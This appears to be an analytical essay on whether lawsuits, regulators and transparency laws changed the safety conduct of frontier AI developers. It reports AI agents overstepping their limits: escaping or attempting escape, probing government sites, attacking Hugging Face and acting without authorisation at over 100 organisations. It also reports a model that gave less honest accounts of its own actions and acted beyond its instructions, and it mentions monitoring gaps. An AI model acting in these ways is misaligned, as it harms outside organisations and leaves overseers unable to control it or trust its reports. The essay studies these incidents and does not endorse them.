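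Florida asked the court to require outside approval for new models, stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors in the state, and bar the chatbot from using first-person language, according to WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026). The state also argued that it didn't need to prove irreparable harm, which would make an order easier to win. OpenAI resumed training three days after Florida filed its motion. The company had promised to restart only when it was confident in its new safeguards by its own judgment, and it tested them by having teams of its AI agents try to escape. The evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, but they hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

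Anthropic, which Florida hadn't sued, began limiting its newest models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI announced its own policy, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). This rough comparison is evidence against Florida's lawsuit as the main cause of OpenAI's policy, since both companies may have been reacting to the same technical danger. It isn't evidence against government pressure in general, because both may also have feared the same new laws. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reports that lawmakers were pressing developers to slow down, although President Trump said he had no plans to slow development.

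The incidents also created legal risk. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. These organisations are unusually well placed to sue over AI harms, because they know they were affected and OpenAI's own records may show what its agents did. A profit-seeking developer would want to avoid creating more potential plaintiffs even if no state had sued it. Liability may therefore have contributed to the pauses, even though Florida's lawsuit probably didn't cause them.

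An incident can also change what a company is willing to pay for safety, even if the law stays the same. Suppose a delay would cost the $200 billion developer in the accident model 0.1% of its value, or $200 million, and would halve the chance of a catastrophe. If the developer puts that chance at 0.1%, the delay saves it only $100 million in expected losses, so it keeps training. If an escape then raises its estimate to 1%, the same delay saves $1 billion in expected losses, so it stops, even though the possible damages haven't changed.

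Not long before, some people had thought that cutting models off from the internet would be too expensive. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had told Fortune that separating data centres from the internet would essentially mean moving research teams into them, and he doubted that this would be worthwhile for one company acting alone. OpenAI found a cheaper way by building a large stored collection of web pages for its models to search. Developers may therefore overestimate the cost of a safety measure at first, particularly before they have a strong reason to look for an alternative.

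The cancelled model differs from the other cases because OpenAI acted on test results before release. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and more likely to go beyond its instructions without asking. Altman called the decision normal business because the model wouldn't have been good for users. That is a plausible commercial reason, so liability may have played no part.

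Competition didn't prevent the pauses, but it may have kept them short. Anthropic said in August that its safeguards already prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, and neither company stopped development altogether (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). The September pause lasted 11 days. By November, OpenAI was saying that its new safety reviews also slowed releases (OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026)). Its release dates over the next few years will be a better measure of how much the reviews delay releases than one short pause.

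### The FTC and the suit to stop development

In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios.

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, but it can put the company under an order, often for 20 years, and seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 to settle claims that it had broken an earlier order. The agency has also made companies delete algorithms they had built with improperly collected data. Losing a model this way could cost a frontier developer more than any likely fine. Anthropic has warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to design its models differently.

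A developer can avoid a charge of deception by keeping its promises or by making fewer of them. Suppose it tells customers that it tests whether every model can help with biological weapons, then skips the tests for a minor update. It could run the tests next time or withdraw the claim. Laws that require a published safety framework make it harder to withdraw such claims, so they may make FTC enforcement more useful. Neither company has publicly attributed a safety measure to this investigation.

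In November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI, asking a San Francisco court to block frontier AI development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. The plaintiffs, the Alliance for Secure AI, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and the Heat Initiative, argue that the companies know they have no reliable way to control their systems and are now handing AI research over to AI.

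An order against all five developers would cost them dearly, but none would lose ground to the other four. Developers outside the lawsuit, including those in China, could use the time to catch up. Such an order would be hard to win, because courts are reluctant to halt a whole business over a disaster that hasn't happened. Even a small chance of losing might matter to a developer, though, since avoiding a 1% chance of an order that cost it $100 billion would be worth $1 billion. Extra spending on safety would reduce that risk only if it could persuade a judge that the company's models were under control. A company that wanted only profit would spend the money on better lawyers instead if they would be more persuasive.

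The nonprofits rely partly on the executives' own words, citing Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world and Dario Amodei's 2025 suggestion that there was a 25% chance of disastrous outcomes. Florida likewise quoted what Altman had told the UN Security Council five days before the state filed its motion. Frank warnings have therefore become evidence against the people who give them. Altman was still giving them almost four months after Florida first sued, but the lawsuits might lead a more cautious executive to say less.

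### The copyright settlement

Anthropic's purchase of printed books is the best evidence that expected liability changed a frontier developer's conduct. The company downloaded millions of pirated books in its early years. Judge William Alsup wrote in his June 2025 ruling that its staff then became less keen on training with them, for legal reasons. In early 2024, months before authors sued in August, the company hired a former Google Books executive to find another source. It bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them.

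The company's records show that it was already worried about being sued when it made the change, so the threat of liability may have influenced it even though the lawsuit came later. A study that looked only for changes after a court case would miss this kind of deterrence. It could also miss safety measures that developers adopted quietly on their lawyers' advice.

Alsup ruled that training on the purchased books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated ones wasn't. US copyright law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per work, with the top rate reserved for wilful infringement. For roughly 500,000 works, that is between $375 million and $75 billion. Anthropic agreed to pay the $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated files.

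Developers have a clear incentive to buy books rather than pirate them. If buying and scanning a book costs $20, doing so for 500,000 books costs $10 million, far less than the minimum damages for pirating them. There is no sign that the settlement also made Claude less likely to cause a catastrophe.

The lawyers for Bowen Wan's parents think OpenAI protected copyright owners more firmly than patients. They note that OpenAI's public rulebook for its models treats refusing to reproduce copyrighted text as a firm rule, while users can override its guidance on medical advice. Legal risk could explain the difference, since copyright owners have strong claims and large budgets, but a firm rule is also easier to write for copying than for medicine. More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, according to OpenAI, and many of them would lose useful answers if it refused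 every question about a prescription.

### What the transparency laws changed

State transparency laws have produced new documents, but most of the largest developers already had safety frameworks. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, and OpenAI says it published its own that December (OpenAI (2025)). Google DeepMind followed in 2024 and Meta in February 2025, all before California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, these companies had promised to publish frameworks. That promise explains the later frameworks better than SB 53, which didn't yet exist. xAI made the same promise but didn't release a finished framework until August 2025, when SB 53 was close to passing, so the law may have influenced xAI more than the others.

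OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy both SB 53 and the EU AI Act. It covers models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models used internally that might get around human oversight. The company's older, voluntary *Preparedness Framework* was already broader in one respect. Its April 2025 version called for safeguards during the development of any model with the most dangerous level of ability, whether or not OpenAI planned to release it.

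SB 53 had been in force for about six months when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI later acknowledged that its monitoring hadn't covered all of the training and other work in which models could use tools, and it extended the monitoring only after the attack. This suggests that requiring a company to publish its precautions and follow them can't make up for precautions the company hasn't thought of.

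The laws could still matter by making promises harder to break. OpenAI's superalignment pledge had no legal force, and the company faced no penalty when it fell short. Under SB 53, a large developer can be fined if it doesn't follow its own framework, and it must publish and justify any major change. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. If the new version drops an expensive commitment, the company will have to explain why in public. The laws will be properly tested when a developer wants to release a model that its own framework requires it to hold back.

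### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Government pressure can also make caution more expensive. In July 2025 Anthropic won a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Defense Department. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government wouldn't accept restrictions, and in early 2026 the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

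Anthropic went to court instead of dropping its limits. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

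The causal evidence is stronger here than in most of the other cases because the designation resulted directly from a dispute over Anthropic's limits. The government said it had a genuine security concern, and the appeals court accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a risk. That reasoning creates a problem for safety, because a developer that can monitor, update or withdraw a model after selling it is better able to stop misuse, but a military customer may see the same ability as a threat.

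The contract was worth only about one day of Anthropic's revenue by the third quarter of 2026. The designation threatened to cost it more, since defence contractors might also have to stop using Claude for military work. A developer that wanted only profit would keep such limits if the gains, such as more business elsewhere or better researchers, outweighed the business lost in Washington. Anthropic's refusal to give way shows that it was willing to lose some money to keep its limits, but it isn't evidence of how a company motivated only by profit would act.

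### Which harms drew a response

| Case | Type of harm | Speed of response | Evidence that legal or government pressure caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI's limits on minors | Frequent and visible | First changes within two months, ban after a year | Moderate |
| ChatGPT's parental controls | Frequent and visible | Five weeks | Moderate for pressure on the industry, weak for the Raine suit alone |
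| OpenAI's work with Canadian police | Visible, but rare | Soon after the shooting became a scandal | Moderate |
| Anthropic's switch to buying books | Frequent and easy to count | Before anyone sued | Strong |
| OpenAI's pauses | Small incidents that pointed to a larger danger | Days to weeks | Weak for Florida's suit |
| State transparency laws | Rare and very large | Mostly before the laws passed | Strong for the new documents, weak for new precautions |
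| The FTC's 2026 investigation | Mixed | No known change yet | None yet |
| The nonprofits' suit | Rare and very large | No known change yet | None yet |
| The Pentagon's designation | Military misuse | Anthropic kept its limits | Strong that the government penalised them |

Legal pressure has a better record of producing traceable changes when harms are frequent and visible. Authors could count their books, and parents could show a court their child's conversations. Laws and lawsuits aimed at preventing catastrophes have mostly produced documents so far, although the nonprofits' suit is only weeks old and Garcia waited a year for Character.AI's ban.

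The pauses complicate this, because they were probably among the most expensive responses in the table, and OpenAI was trying to prevent something much worse than the incidents that prompted them. How visible an incident is seems to matter more than how often such incidents happen. Nobody had been killed or seriously hurt when OpenAI cut its strongest models off from the internet, but it did so only after a model had broken into a real company or reached the real internet.

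Nine cases are too few to settle the question, especially since several involve the same company and all of them attracted press coverage. Frequent harms also lead to more lawsuits, which give developers more chances to respond. The two types of harm also overlap in court. The eight states sued mainly over harm to young users, but they also asked judges to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values. If the states win that request, courts will have applied ordinary consumer-protection law to a danger that has not yet harmed any consumer.

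Developers have also taken precautions against some catastrophes without an incident or lawsuit to prompt them. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter security and filters for Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Nobody had sued over such a weapon, and SB 53 was not yet law. Anthropic was following its own voluntary framework, even though the filters used extra computing power and blocked some harmless requests by mistake.
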